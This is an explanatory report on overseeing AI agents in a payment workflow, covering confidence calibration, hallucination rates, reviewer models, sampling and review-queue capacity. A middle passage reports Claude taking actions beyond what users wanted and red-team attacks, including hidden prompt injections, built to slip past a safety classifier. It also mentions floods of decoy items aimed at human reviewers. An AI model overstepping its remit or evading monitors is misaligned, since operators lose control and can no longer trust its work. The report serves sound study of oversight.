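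According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities a model calculates for each possible next word separate right answers from wrong ones much better than its reported confidence does, but a company that rents its model from a vendor may not be able to see them.

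Larger models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are heavily penalised. Two models beat the human tester, and more reasoning usually helped. Yet several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true odds. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. A company therefore can't assume that its thresholds will still be valid after it upgrades its model.

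The company can correct the scores by checking past cases. If the assistant was right on 82% of the payments it scored at 95%, the company can read 95% as 82%. A more formal method, *temperature scaling*, fits a single number that makes all the scores more or less extreme. *Conformal* methods return a set of answers large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. A faint scan might produce both $1,100 and $7,100, and the company would send any payment with two candidates to a person. All of these methods assume that new invoices resemble the old ones, so the company has to repeat them when the model or invoice layout changes.

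### How often leading models guess

Sometimes a model replies that it doesn't know, so the company can identify an exception without interpreting a score. Leading models differ widely in how often they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with 3,000 factual questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

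| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives the OpenAI figures, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, late October 2026) gives those for Opus and for Carbon at high effort. Of 40 questions that each model failed to answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would have guessed on about 24 and Gemini 4 Argon on about 2. The two Carbon figures suggest that changing a setting can matter as much as changing vendors.

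A model can have a low rate without being able to answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, more than half of the 21 it did not get right. It makes few errors because it can answer more questions correctly, but it still often guesses when it lacks the answer.

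Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, since these encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. This behaviour can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since revised its questions, so those figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table.

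The questions test a model's recall, whereas the payment assistant reads documents. The company could test its own assistant by blanking out the amount on 50 old invoices and counting how often the assistant gives an amount anyway.

### Agreement, source checks and rule checks

Stated confidence has three main alternatives.

| Signal | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across repeated answers | Unstable readings, such as a smudged digit | Mistakes the model makes every time |
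| Source check | Values that appear nowhere in the document | Real values used for the wrong purpose |
| Rule check | Any breach of a rule that somebody wrote | Failures that nobody anticipated |

To check agreement, the company has the assistant read an invoice five times and compares the amounts. If three readings give $1,100 and two give $7,100, a person looks at the original. In Yagubyan's study, office agents were right far more often when they used a stable sequence of tools, which suggests that instability is a useful warning. But they still got almost one in ten of the stable tasks wrong. Five readings also cost about five times as much as one. The company should repeat only the reading, because an agent that repeated the whole run might prepare five payments.

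In a source check, the assistant has to identify where in the invoice it found each value, and an ordinary program confirms that the value is there. COSO recommends requiring citations for all important outputs of systems that make judgements or forecasts. A citation can be genuine and still not support the answer. For example, $5,950 may appear on the invoice, but as the subtotal before tax. A person or another model therefore has to judge whether the cited passage supports the answer.

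Work can also look complete but contain claims its sources don't support. Artificial Analysis runs a test of AI agents on legal work, developed with the legal AI company Harvey, and grades each document against a list of criteria. It now also checks every document against the source files, and gives no credit to one that meets every criterion but contains important made-up information.

A rule check is an exact test run by ordinary software, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total or whether the bank account is the one on file. Rule checks are cheap to run and give the same result every time, and staff can explain exactly which checks a payment has passed. They catch only the failures that somebody has thought of in advance.

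Agreement and stated confidence both depend on the model's own behaviour, so a model that makes the same mistake every time, with high confidence, passes both. Source and rule checks use evidence from outside the model. If the company can write an exact check, it should rely on that before any score.

### Failures that raise no signal

A *silent failure* produces no error message, low score or flag. COSO's two cases involving billing patterns and scanned faxes show how this happens.

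In the billing case, the system failed to record an accrual (an expense a company enters in its accounts before the bill arrives) after a supplier switched to quarterly billing. A confidence score could not have flagged the missing accrual, because there was no output to score. Checking the entries the system did make against their sources would not have helped either, because those entries may all have been correct.

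Staff found the gap only at month-end, which delayed the accounts, and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team added an alert for changed billing patterns, and the controller now reviews the accrual logic every month-end. The team also set limits on unexplained differences, and any difference over the limit triggers an immediate investigation.

A check needs a list of what should be there to find something missing. The payment company could list the suppliers that normally bill every month and flag any whose invoice has not arrived by the tenth. An ordinary program can do this, and it would work even if the assistant had never received the invoice.

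In the contract case, the tool that performed poorly on scanned faxes was used to find "termination for convenience" clauses, which let a party end a contract without giving a reason. If such a tool can't read a clause and reports that the contract has none, its report looks the same as a correct report on a contract without the clause.

Overall accuracy can hide poor results on one type of document, so organisations should measure accuracy separately for each type. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool is right on 98% of 950 clean PDFs and 60% of 50 faxes. Its overall accuracy is about 96%, which sounds fine, but it gets 20 of the 50 faxes wrong.

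The legal team passed low-confidence faxes to human reviewers and added a program that identifies the type of document. The team also required reviewers to confirm each extraction before anyone based a legal decision on it. Identifying the document type is the safer of the two automatic measures because it works even if the tool's confidence stays high on a bad scan.

COSO also advises watching for shifts in the overall pattern of confidence scores. Suppose 85% of payments usually score above 0.95, and the share jumps to 97% after a vendor's update. The exception queue shrinks, so nobody is likely to complain. The new model may be better, or it may just give higher scores to the same mistakes. The company can find out only by checking the newly released payments.

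### What reviewer models miss

A reviewer model can look for faults that nobody wrote a rule for. Its catch rate depends heavily on the model and on the kind of error. *Jev-LiteMAS* planted errors in the work of AI agents solving maths and coding tasks. A large reviewer model caught 97% of the errors in maths and 92% in code, while a small one caught 61% and 45%.

The small model also raised the fewest false alarms, with none in maths and under 1% in code, compared with 1% and 5% for the large model. Staff complain about false alarms but not about errors they never see, so a company that judged reviewing models by complaints would choose the small one.

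The same experiment suggests that a reviewer that stops nine in ten planted errors may do little about a model's own mistakes. The agents and the large reviewer used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When nobody planted errors, the agents' final code was wrong in 14% of tasks without the reviewer and in about 13% with it. Some of those tasks may have been too hard for the model, which also had to repair whatever the reviewer flagged.

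One explanation is that models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were also highly correlated across developers.

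This weakens the case for comparing two models' answers. The estimate that both would misread the same invoice only once every 25 working days was based on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each model still misreads one invoice in 100, but when one misreads an invoice, the other does too 30% of the time. If they give the same wrong amount for 60% of the invoices they both misread, about seven wrong amounts would pass the comparison every ten working days.

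Reviewer models can also be lenient towards work that resembles their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. A company can test for leniency by collecting known errors from its own assistant and from another vendor's model, then comparing how many of each the reviewer catches.

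Some misses have nothing to do with similarity. Anthropic tested the original version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

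The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test set could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Any organisation that builds its tests from known incidents has the same problem.

### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, later spent two weeks trying to get synthetic attacks past the classifier. It inserted the attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

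The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 120 attacks out of 1,000, the new one would miss about 78, including about 18 that the old one had caught. Any change to a reviewer model can undo something that used to work, so a company should repeat its old tests as well as adding new ones.

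Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report a separate miss rate for the unseen attacks, which are the better evidence because it could adjust the classifier to the shared ones. It also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Ordinary mistakes might be easier to catch, but the older version's 17% figure for real actions is a reason not to assume so.

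### Combining different models with exact checks

A second check adds most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a reviewer model catches 80 of 100 wrong payments. A second model from the same family would also catch 80 by itself, but might find only 4 of the 20 that the first one missed, bringing the total to 84. A program that searches the ledger and compares bank accounts might catch only 50 by itself, but if those included 10 of the 20 that the reviewer model missed, it would bring the total to 90.

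Exact checks complement language models because they don't depend on the same training data. If two models misread a smudged digit as a 1, a sum check will still show that the invoice lines don't add up to the total. The payment company could run exact checks on every payment and use a reviewer model for questions that rules handle badly, such as whether "site services, phase 2" matches what the buyer ordered. It could add a model from another vendor for the top risk tier only.

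Each extra check also adds false alarms. Three checks that each wrongly hold 3% of the day's 380 sound payments could create up to 34 false alarms, which would take more than 3 hours to review. A check that rarely finds anything the others miss isn't worth the extra review time.

### Sampling released payments

No combination of signals can show how many errors all of them missed. People have to estimate that number by checking a random sample of the outputs the company released. COSO recommends that people review a sample of transactions against criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, written for the particular use.

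A program should choose the sample at random from all the payments released that day. A supervisor who picks odd-looking payments may find more errors but can't use them to estimate the total. One who always takes the first 20 of the day will miss a fault that starts at noon.

With 4 errors among the 340 payments released each day, a daily sample of 20 contains an average of 20 × 4 ÷ 340, or about 0.24 errors, which is roughly one every four days. The sample will contain no errors on nearly four days in five, and none for a whole working week about three weeks in ten. A week with no errors in the sample is therefore very weak evidence that the flags are working.

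A month's sampling is more useful but still imprecise. Over 20 working days, the company checks 400 payments and should find about five errors. That is a rate of 1.25%, but the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.9%, or between one and ten wrong payments a day. The sample is large enough to detect a disastrous rise in errors, but not a gradual one.

The people who check the sample also miss errors. If they catch 70% of the errors planted to test them, the company should divide the number of real errors they find by 0.7 to estimate how many the sample contains.

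### The rule of three

Suppose the company checks *n* payments and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and one error doesn't make another more likely, the chance of that result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is conventionally the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

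*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under the *rule of three*, if a sample of *n* contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 supports a claim that the error rate is under 1%, and one of 3,000 supports a claim that it is under 0.1%. At 20 payments a day, collecting these samples takes 15 and 150 working days.

The limit rises quickly once errors appear. With one error it is about 4.7/*n*, so one error in 300 payments supports only the claim that the error rate is under 1.6%. The company must not restart the count after each error and wait for 300 clean payments in a row, because even a poor system will eventually produce them. It should start a new count when the model, prompt or rules change, because the old sample came from a different system. If the checkers catch only 70% of errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.4%, not 1%.

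The rule of three is also useful for judging vendors' claims. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Trajectory ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. By the rule, the success rate is below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If we count only the 72 scenarios, the limit for a new scenario of the same kind could be as high as 4%. The result also provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode.

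### Checking more of the high-risk payments

The company can find more errors with the same effort by sampling risky payments more heavily. Suppose 40 of the 340 released payments involve a new supplier, an unfamiliar invoice layout or a large amount, and that these include 3 of the 4 errors. If the company checks 10 of the 40 and 10 of the other 300, it will find about four errors a week instead of about one.

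The company then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Over a month it checks 200 payments from each group and might find 15 errors among the risky ones (7.5%) and 1 among the routine ones (0.5%). The 40 risky and 300 routine payments released each day would then contain about 4.5 errors (40 × 7.5% + 300 × 0.5%). Dividing the 16 errors by the 400 payments checked would give 4%, or almost 14 wrong payments a day, about three times the weighted estimate.

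It would be a mistake to stop sampling routine payments altogether, because the company judges risk from what it already knows, and silent failures tend to occur where nobody expected trouble. In the accrual case, the supplier had probably looked like one of the safest.

### Correcting a reviewer model's error count

A reviewer model can check every released payment, which people can't, but its count of errors will be wrong. People can correct the count by checking some of the payments the model marked as wrong and some it cleared.

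Suppose a slow, thorough model checks all 6,800 payments released in a month and marks 100 as wrong. People check those 100 and confirm 60 errors. They also check a random 300 of the 6,700 payments the model cleared and find one error, which suggests about 22 errors among all the cleared payments. The corrected total is about 82 errors (60 + 22), or 1.2% of payments. The model's count of 100 was close to this only because its 22 or so misses offset some of its 40 false alarms.

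People check 400 payments and find 61 errors that the company can correct. Ordinary random sampling of the same number would have found about five. The estimated total still depends heavily on the one error found among the 300 cleared payments. It would have been 60 if people had found no errors there, and about 105 if they had found two.

A model this good should also run before the payments go out. It would add five exceptions a day, three of them real errors. People would still need to sample the payments it cleared.

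### Before loosening a threshold

Sampling is most valuable just before a company lets software release more work. In the automatic posting example, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would automate a group of matches with a 6% error rate, well above the break-even point of 3.6%. The company can find this out by sampling those matches while people still handle them.

An organisation shouldn't treat existing approvals as proof that the agent's matches are right, because reviewers who saw its suggestions may have accepted them too easily. Someone else should work out the correct matches from the records, without seeing the agent's answers or the reviewers' decisions.

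The company could check 175 randomly chosen matches with scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and lower the threshold only if at most two are wrong. With two errors in 175, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3.6%. A group with a 6% error rate would pass this test less than once in 500 attempts, while a group with a 1% error rate would pass about three times in four. Requiring no errors in a sample of 83 would give the same upper limit with less checking, but a group with a 1% error rate would fail more than half the time.

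The company should decide the sample size and pass mark before anyone sees the results. COSO also recommends setting explicit triggers for retraining, reconfiguring or rolling back a system. Here the company could agree in advance to restore the 0.95 threshold if a later sample of the same size and score range contains more than two errors.

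## Does review keep up at hundreds of runs a day?

Daily samples, seeded errors and threshold tests take time from the people who also work through the exception queue. The payment company's 60 daily exceptions already take 6 hours to review, and its one reviewer has only 5. After 20 working days the backlog is 200 exceptions, or four days' work.

Reviewing all 400 payments would take 40 hours a day. Eight reviewers could cover exactly that, leaving no spare time for illness, a difficult invoice or a busy morning.

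The workload also depends on what the software flags. Jarmak points out that a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions but 10,000 in a million. If each of the 400 runs involves 50 actions, a monitor that judges all 20,000 and wrongly flags 1% of them produces 200 false alarms a day, which take people 20 hours to review. The company can avoid some of this work by combining all the flags from one run into a single case.

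### Why a nearly full queue is slow

A queue can form even when reviewers have enough time overall, because exceptions arrive unevenly. Reviewers cannot use idle time in a quiet half hour to clear exceptions that have not yet arrived. The fuller their day, the fewer quiet spells they have to catch up.

Suppose the company hires a second reviewer and can now review 100 exceptions a day. The standard M/M/2 model estimates how long each exception waits. It assumes that exceptions arrive at random over the five review hours, that review times vary randomly around an average, and that both reviewers take the next case from a shared queue.

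Let *ρ* be the share of the reviewers' time in use and *τ* the average review time, here 6 minutes. An exception has to wait only if both reviewers are busy, which has probability 2*ρ*² ÷ (1 + *ρ*). Those that do wait spend an average of *τ* ÷ [2(1 − *ρ*)] in the queue. Multiplying the two gives the average wait for all exceptions:

*W* = *τ* × *ρ*² ÷ (1 − *ρ*²).

With 60 exceptions a day, *ρ* is 0.6 and the average wait is 6 × 0.36 ÷ 0.64, or about 3 minutes.

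| Exceptions a day | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 80 | 80% | 11 minutes |
| 90 | 90% | 26 minutes |
| 96 | 96% | 70 minutes |
| 104 | More than they have | Grows without limit |

If exceptions rise 60%, from 60 to 96 a day, the average wait becomes about 21 times as long. At 104 a day, the backlog grows by about 4 a day and would reach about 80 after 20 working days. Naito applies Little's law to review queues, which gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of items that people clear each day. A new exception would therefore wait most of a day.

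The waits in the table are long-run averages, counted in review hours, with unfinished work carried over to the next day. At 96 exceptions a day, a queue that starts empty would take weeks to reach its average length, so a company that tried this staffing level for a week could easily conclude that it works.

Whether a wait matters depends on the deadline. At 96 exceptions a day, about one in five waits more than two hours for review. That may be acceptable for payments sent in a batch at 4 p.m., but not for a customer waiting in a chat.

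Larger teams can work closer to their limit because their members are less likely to all be busy at once. If the company had nine people reviewing every payment instead of eight, the same kind of model gives an average wait of about 4 minutes, even with the reviewers busy 89% of the time. With only two reviewers that busy, exceptions would wait about 23 minutes on average.

A shared queue also shortens the wait. If the company gave each of its two reviewers a separate queue of 48 exceptions a day, the average wait would double to more than two hours, because one person could be idle while the other had a backlog. Some cases need a particular reviewer's knowledge or authority, but training each person to cover most of the other's work would shorten the wait.

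### Where real queues differ

In practice, exceptions often arrive in batches. If the assistant works overnight and all 60 exceptions are waiting in the morning, the two reviewers still finish in 3 hours, but the average wait is 87 minutes instead of 3 minutes.

Review times can also vary more than the model assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for a single queue in which people either do tasks themselves or check AI drafts. For one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is

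*W* = [*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c*²) ÷ 2] × *τ*,

where *c* is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its average. The first factor measures congestion and the second measures variability. Bursts of arrivals make the second factor larger.

A tool can therefore lengthen the average wait even though it shortens the average review. Suppose one reviewer gets 40 exceptions a day and each takes exactly 6 minutes. The average wait is 12 minutes. An AI-written case summary then cuts each review to 4 minutes, but it misleads the reviewer in one case in 50, and correcting the mistake takes another hour. Including corrections, the average time per case falls to 5.2 minutes, so a manager who measured only that would report an improvement, but the average wait rises to 21 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap the "variance wedge".

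Repairs also determine whether AI relieves an overloaded team. Suppose a clerk needs 8 minutes to process an invoice by hand and 6 minutes to review one processed by AI. If 5% of reviewed invoices later need an hour's repair by the same team, the AI route takes an average of 9 minutes per invoice, so using AI for more invoices would increase the team's workload.

Most importantly, people change how they work when the queue is long. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one output delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to keep the whole workflow moving will check only the riskier outputs, and check even those less thoroughly. Many queueing models ignore this. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when to send an AI's work to people, assumes that human work is always perfect and suggests adding fatigue in future research. A company can't assume that a short queue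 means careful review, because reviewers may have kept it short by checking less.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that went through this kind of growth. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests each of them merged, using AI. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

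Developers reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
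| Human approval without comments | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed 68% of the larger volume, about 2.4 times as many pull requests as they reviewed before. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

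The delays followed a similar pattern. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish. This figure later fell because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through careful human review. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the equivalent figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth.

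Code quality did not visibly collapse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it does not show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. People revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Code that is slightly insecure or hard to maintain can stay in place for years, and people are less likely to notice it when they read a smaller share of the changes.

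Even if the revert rate holds steady, three times as many changes means about three times as many reverts. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

AI review also expanded while the share of changes that people reviewed fell. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have had to keep full human review for a random group of changes and compare the faults that later appeared in that group with those in the other changes.

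Other organisations may have accepted longer delays instead. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91% and their bug counts by 9%. This is second-hand evidence from a vendor and doesn't establish that AI caused the changes.

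### How reviewers adapted

AI review has not solved the problem of keeping up with the volume of reviews at the large software company that Newman and colleagues studied either. Of the developers surveyed, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and far more said it had made their reviews better and faster than said it had made them worse and slower. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. One of them had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

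Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% of developers have found it harder to keep up and 22% have found it easier. In addition, 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said this happens less often. One developer complained that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Developers rated an extra check before human review as the most helpful remedy. The author reviews their own change, often with AI, and corrects it before asking a colleague to review it. Some teams also don't send a change to a reviewer until it passes its automated tests, and 18% of respondents had seen their team block changes that were too large or complex. Newman and colleagues did not test whether fewer faults got through as a result.

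The payment company could do something similar by attaching the invoice, the order and any earlier payments to every case before it reaches the queue. If this cut the average review from 6 minutes to 4 without causing more repairs, the average wait at 96 exceptions a day would fall from 70 minutes to about 3.

Reviewers also decide for themselves what to focus on. About 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could contribute most, and a similar share looked briefly at each change before deciding whether to review it fully, wait or skip it. This is sensible, but if each person makes the choice privately, the organisation doesn't know which changes got only a glance. Making the choice openly through risk tiers would be safer.

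### What the workflow has to survive

A single fault can produce more exceptions in a morning than reviewers can clear in a day, so staffing for an average day is not enough.

Suppose the vendor updates the model overnight, and the new version misreads the dates on one common invoice layout. By noon the queue contains 150 exceptions with the same cause, which would take 15 hours to review one by one. The system should group exceptions by the rule they broke, the invoice layout and the model version, and turn any large group into a single incident. The accounts payable manager can then pause invoices with that layout, have someone examine a few, restore the old version and run all 150 again.

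Nobody should approve the group in bulk, because at the usual error rate seven or eight of those payments would be wrong for other reasons. The reruns also need a rate limit. Jarmak warns that unrestricted retries add work when a system has the least capacity, and recommends spreading them out and reserving some capacity for recovery.

**Duplicate runs.** A run may crash after sending a payment to the bank but before recording it. A replacement run would then find the invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again. In the method Jarmak describes, the system gives each payment a permanent identifier and records the intended payment before contacting the bank. The replacement run finds that record and reuses the identifier, so the bank's system returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the bank's system can't do this, a person has to check what happened before anyone tries again.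 The queue should also allow only one open case per invoice, so that two reviewers cannot each approve a copy.

A case file may be accurate when the system creates it but out of date by the time a reviewer opens it. If a supplier sends a credit note while an exception is waiting, the reviewer may approve the full amount from the old file. The system should refresh the evidence when the reviewer opens the case and attach the approval to that version of the payment. As at any approval gate, a final check just before release covers later changes.

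**Absent reviewers.** A reviewer may open a case and be called away. The system can assign each case for a limited time, such as 30 minutes, and give the assignment a number. If the time runs out, the case goes to someone else under a new number, and the system rejects any late decision that carries the old one. Jarmak describes this technique for software workers that have lost their authority without detecting it, and it should work equally well for people.

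Longer absences need trained deputies. If one of the two reviewers takes ten working days off while 60 exceptions arrive each day, the other falls 100 behind, and together they clear the backlog in two and a half days. At 96 exceptions a day, the backlog reaches 460. Catching up then takes 115 working days, because the two reviewers together can clear only 4 more a day than arrive.

If reviewers always take the most urgent case, some minor ones may never be reviewed. Suppose 104 exceptions arrive each day, 30 of them minor, and reviewers can handle 100. Four minor cases are left over each day, and a small supplier could wait months for $80. The company can raise a case's priority as it gets older, or reserve half an hour a day for the oldest cases. It should also track the age of the oldest case, because the average wait can be short even when a few cases wait indefinitely.

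**Failure of the flagging system.** When flagging software stops working, the queue gets shorter, which can look like an improvement. If the system releases payments only with a recorded verdict, it will hold any payment that wasn't checked. But this safeguard won't help if the software keeps running and passes everything. Jarmak distinguishes between whether a check ran properly on the right item and whether its judgement is any good. An organisation has to test both. The payment company could send an invoice it knows is faulty through the system every hour, with the payment blocked, and raise an alarm if the system fails to flag it.

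An unusually low flag rate should also trigger an alarm. If runs are independent and 15% are flagged on average, a day with 400 runs would rarely produce fewer than about 40 flags by chance, so a day with only 25 deserves investigation.

### Capacity thresholds and what to measure

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can properly examine their work. This can continue for a long time before an identifiable failure gets through. They recommend setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, risk tier and time period.

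At the payment company, a reviewer can examine at most 50 ordinary exceptions a day. A threshold of 40 would leave a fifth of the time free for busy periods and difficult cases. Changes to bank details need a phone call to the supplier. If each takes 15 minutes, a reviewer can handle at most 20 a day, so a single limit for all types of work would be misleading.

Reid and colleagues also list measures that can reveal when review is failing. The warning signs below are invented.

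| Measure | Warning sign | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | The oldest exception has waited more than a day. | There is too much work, or reviewers keep passing over minor cases. |
| Approvals per hour | One reviewer's rate rises from 8 to 25. | The reviewer is rushing. |
| Time per item | The median falls from 6 minutes to 90 seconds. | Reviewers are skipping steps, or the case files have improved. |
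| Escalation rate | Reviewers stop passing difficult cases on. | They are guessing because escalation takes too long. |
| Override rate, the share of AI proposals that reviewers reject or change | The rate falls from 19% to 5%. | The assistant has improved, or reviewers have stopped checking. |
| Catch rate for seeded errors | The rate falls from 70% to 40%. | Reviewers are missing more faults. |

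The company has to read these measures together. If reviews get faster and reviewers still catch the same share of seeded errors, the case files have probably become easier to use. If reviewers spend less time per item and catch a smaller share of the errors, they are keeping up by checking less.

### What to do when the queue is full

When the workload exceeds the threshold, Reid and colleagues would have the system slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The choice depends on the work:

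- Delay suits payments that are not yet due. If 120 exceptions arrive on a day when the company can review 100, it can move the 20 least urgent to the next day.
- Pausing suits work that the organisation starts itself, such as coding agents that tidy up old software. Pausing the payment assistant would not stop suppliers from sending invoices.
- Extra reviewers help during a long overload, but new ones need training. For a sudden burst, the company needs people in other jobs who already know how to review payments and have practised recently.

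The company should make this choice in advance and write down what triggers it. For example, when 50 exceptions are waiting, which is two and a half hours' work for two reviewers, the system could stop accepting low-priority runs and alert the accounts payable manager. Without such a rule, people under pressure will probably do what is easiest and review faster or flag less, which shortens the queue but lets more errors through.

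Another response, releasing an exception automatically if nobody has reviewed it within a set time, lets through payments that were held because there was reason to doubt them. It keeps the queue short and prevents complaints about late payments, but more than one exception in four at the payment company is wrong, compared with about one in 85 of the payments it releases without review. If 200 exceptions arrived in a day and the company could review only 100, a timeout would release the other 100, and at the usual rate about 27 of them would be wrong.

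The timeout would also remove the control when the company needed it most, because a burst of exceptions often means that something has broken. A fraudster could easily exploit the timeout by sending hundreds of odd but harmless invoices, then waiting for the false one to be released unread. *Oversight Has a Capacity* notes that researchers have already studied attacks that flood human reviewers. The usual measures might not reveal the problem, since no exception would be older than the time limit.

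*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, requires every escalation to have a time limit based on how long the action remains reversible. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses the action. The paper argues that escalation without a time limit is "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight. For the payment company, this means an exception still unreviewed at 4 p.m. misses the batch and stays on hold, and the manager gets a list of the held payments.

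Refusing by default can also cause harm. A late payment may bring a penalty or stop a delivery, and waiting may be more dangerous than acting in some kinds of work, such as installing an urgent security fix. The organisation should identify those cases beforehand and give each one a fallback, such as a deputy on call or a smaller, reversible action. If the payment company decides that some exceptions are minor enough to release when the queue is full, it should write that into the flagging rule, test it like any other threshold change, and sample the payments that go out.

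## Who answers for an output that no person read?

Suppose a supplier reissues a $2,400 invoice three weeks after the original, with a new number and date. The payment company's duplicate check looks for the same invoice number, or for a similar amount within 14 days, so it finds nothing. The system releases the payment without anyone reading it, and the company pays the same bill twice even though every rule worked as written.

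Somebody who asks who is responsible may mean any of three things:

- Legal liability: who has to compensate the people an error harms?
- Ownership of the control: who inside the organisation has to explain why the control let the error through, and change it if necessary?
- Power to intervene: if a person did review the output, could that person really have changed the result?

Here the company bears the loss until the supplier returns the money, and the accounts payable manager is responsible for the duplicate check. No one reviewed the output, but if a clerk had clicked "approve" on a screen that showed only the assistant's summary, colleagues might well have blamed the clerk.

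### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal considered who was liable for an automated answer that no employee had checked. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

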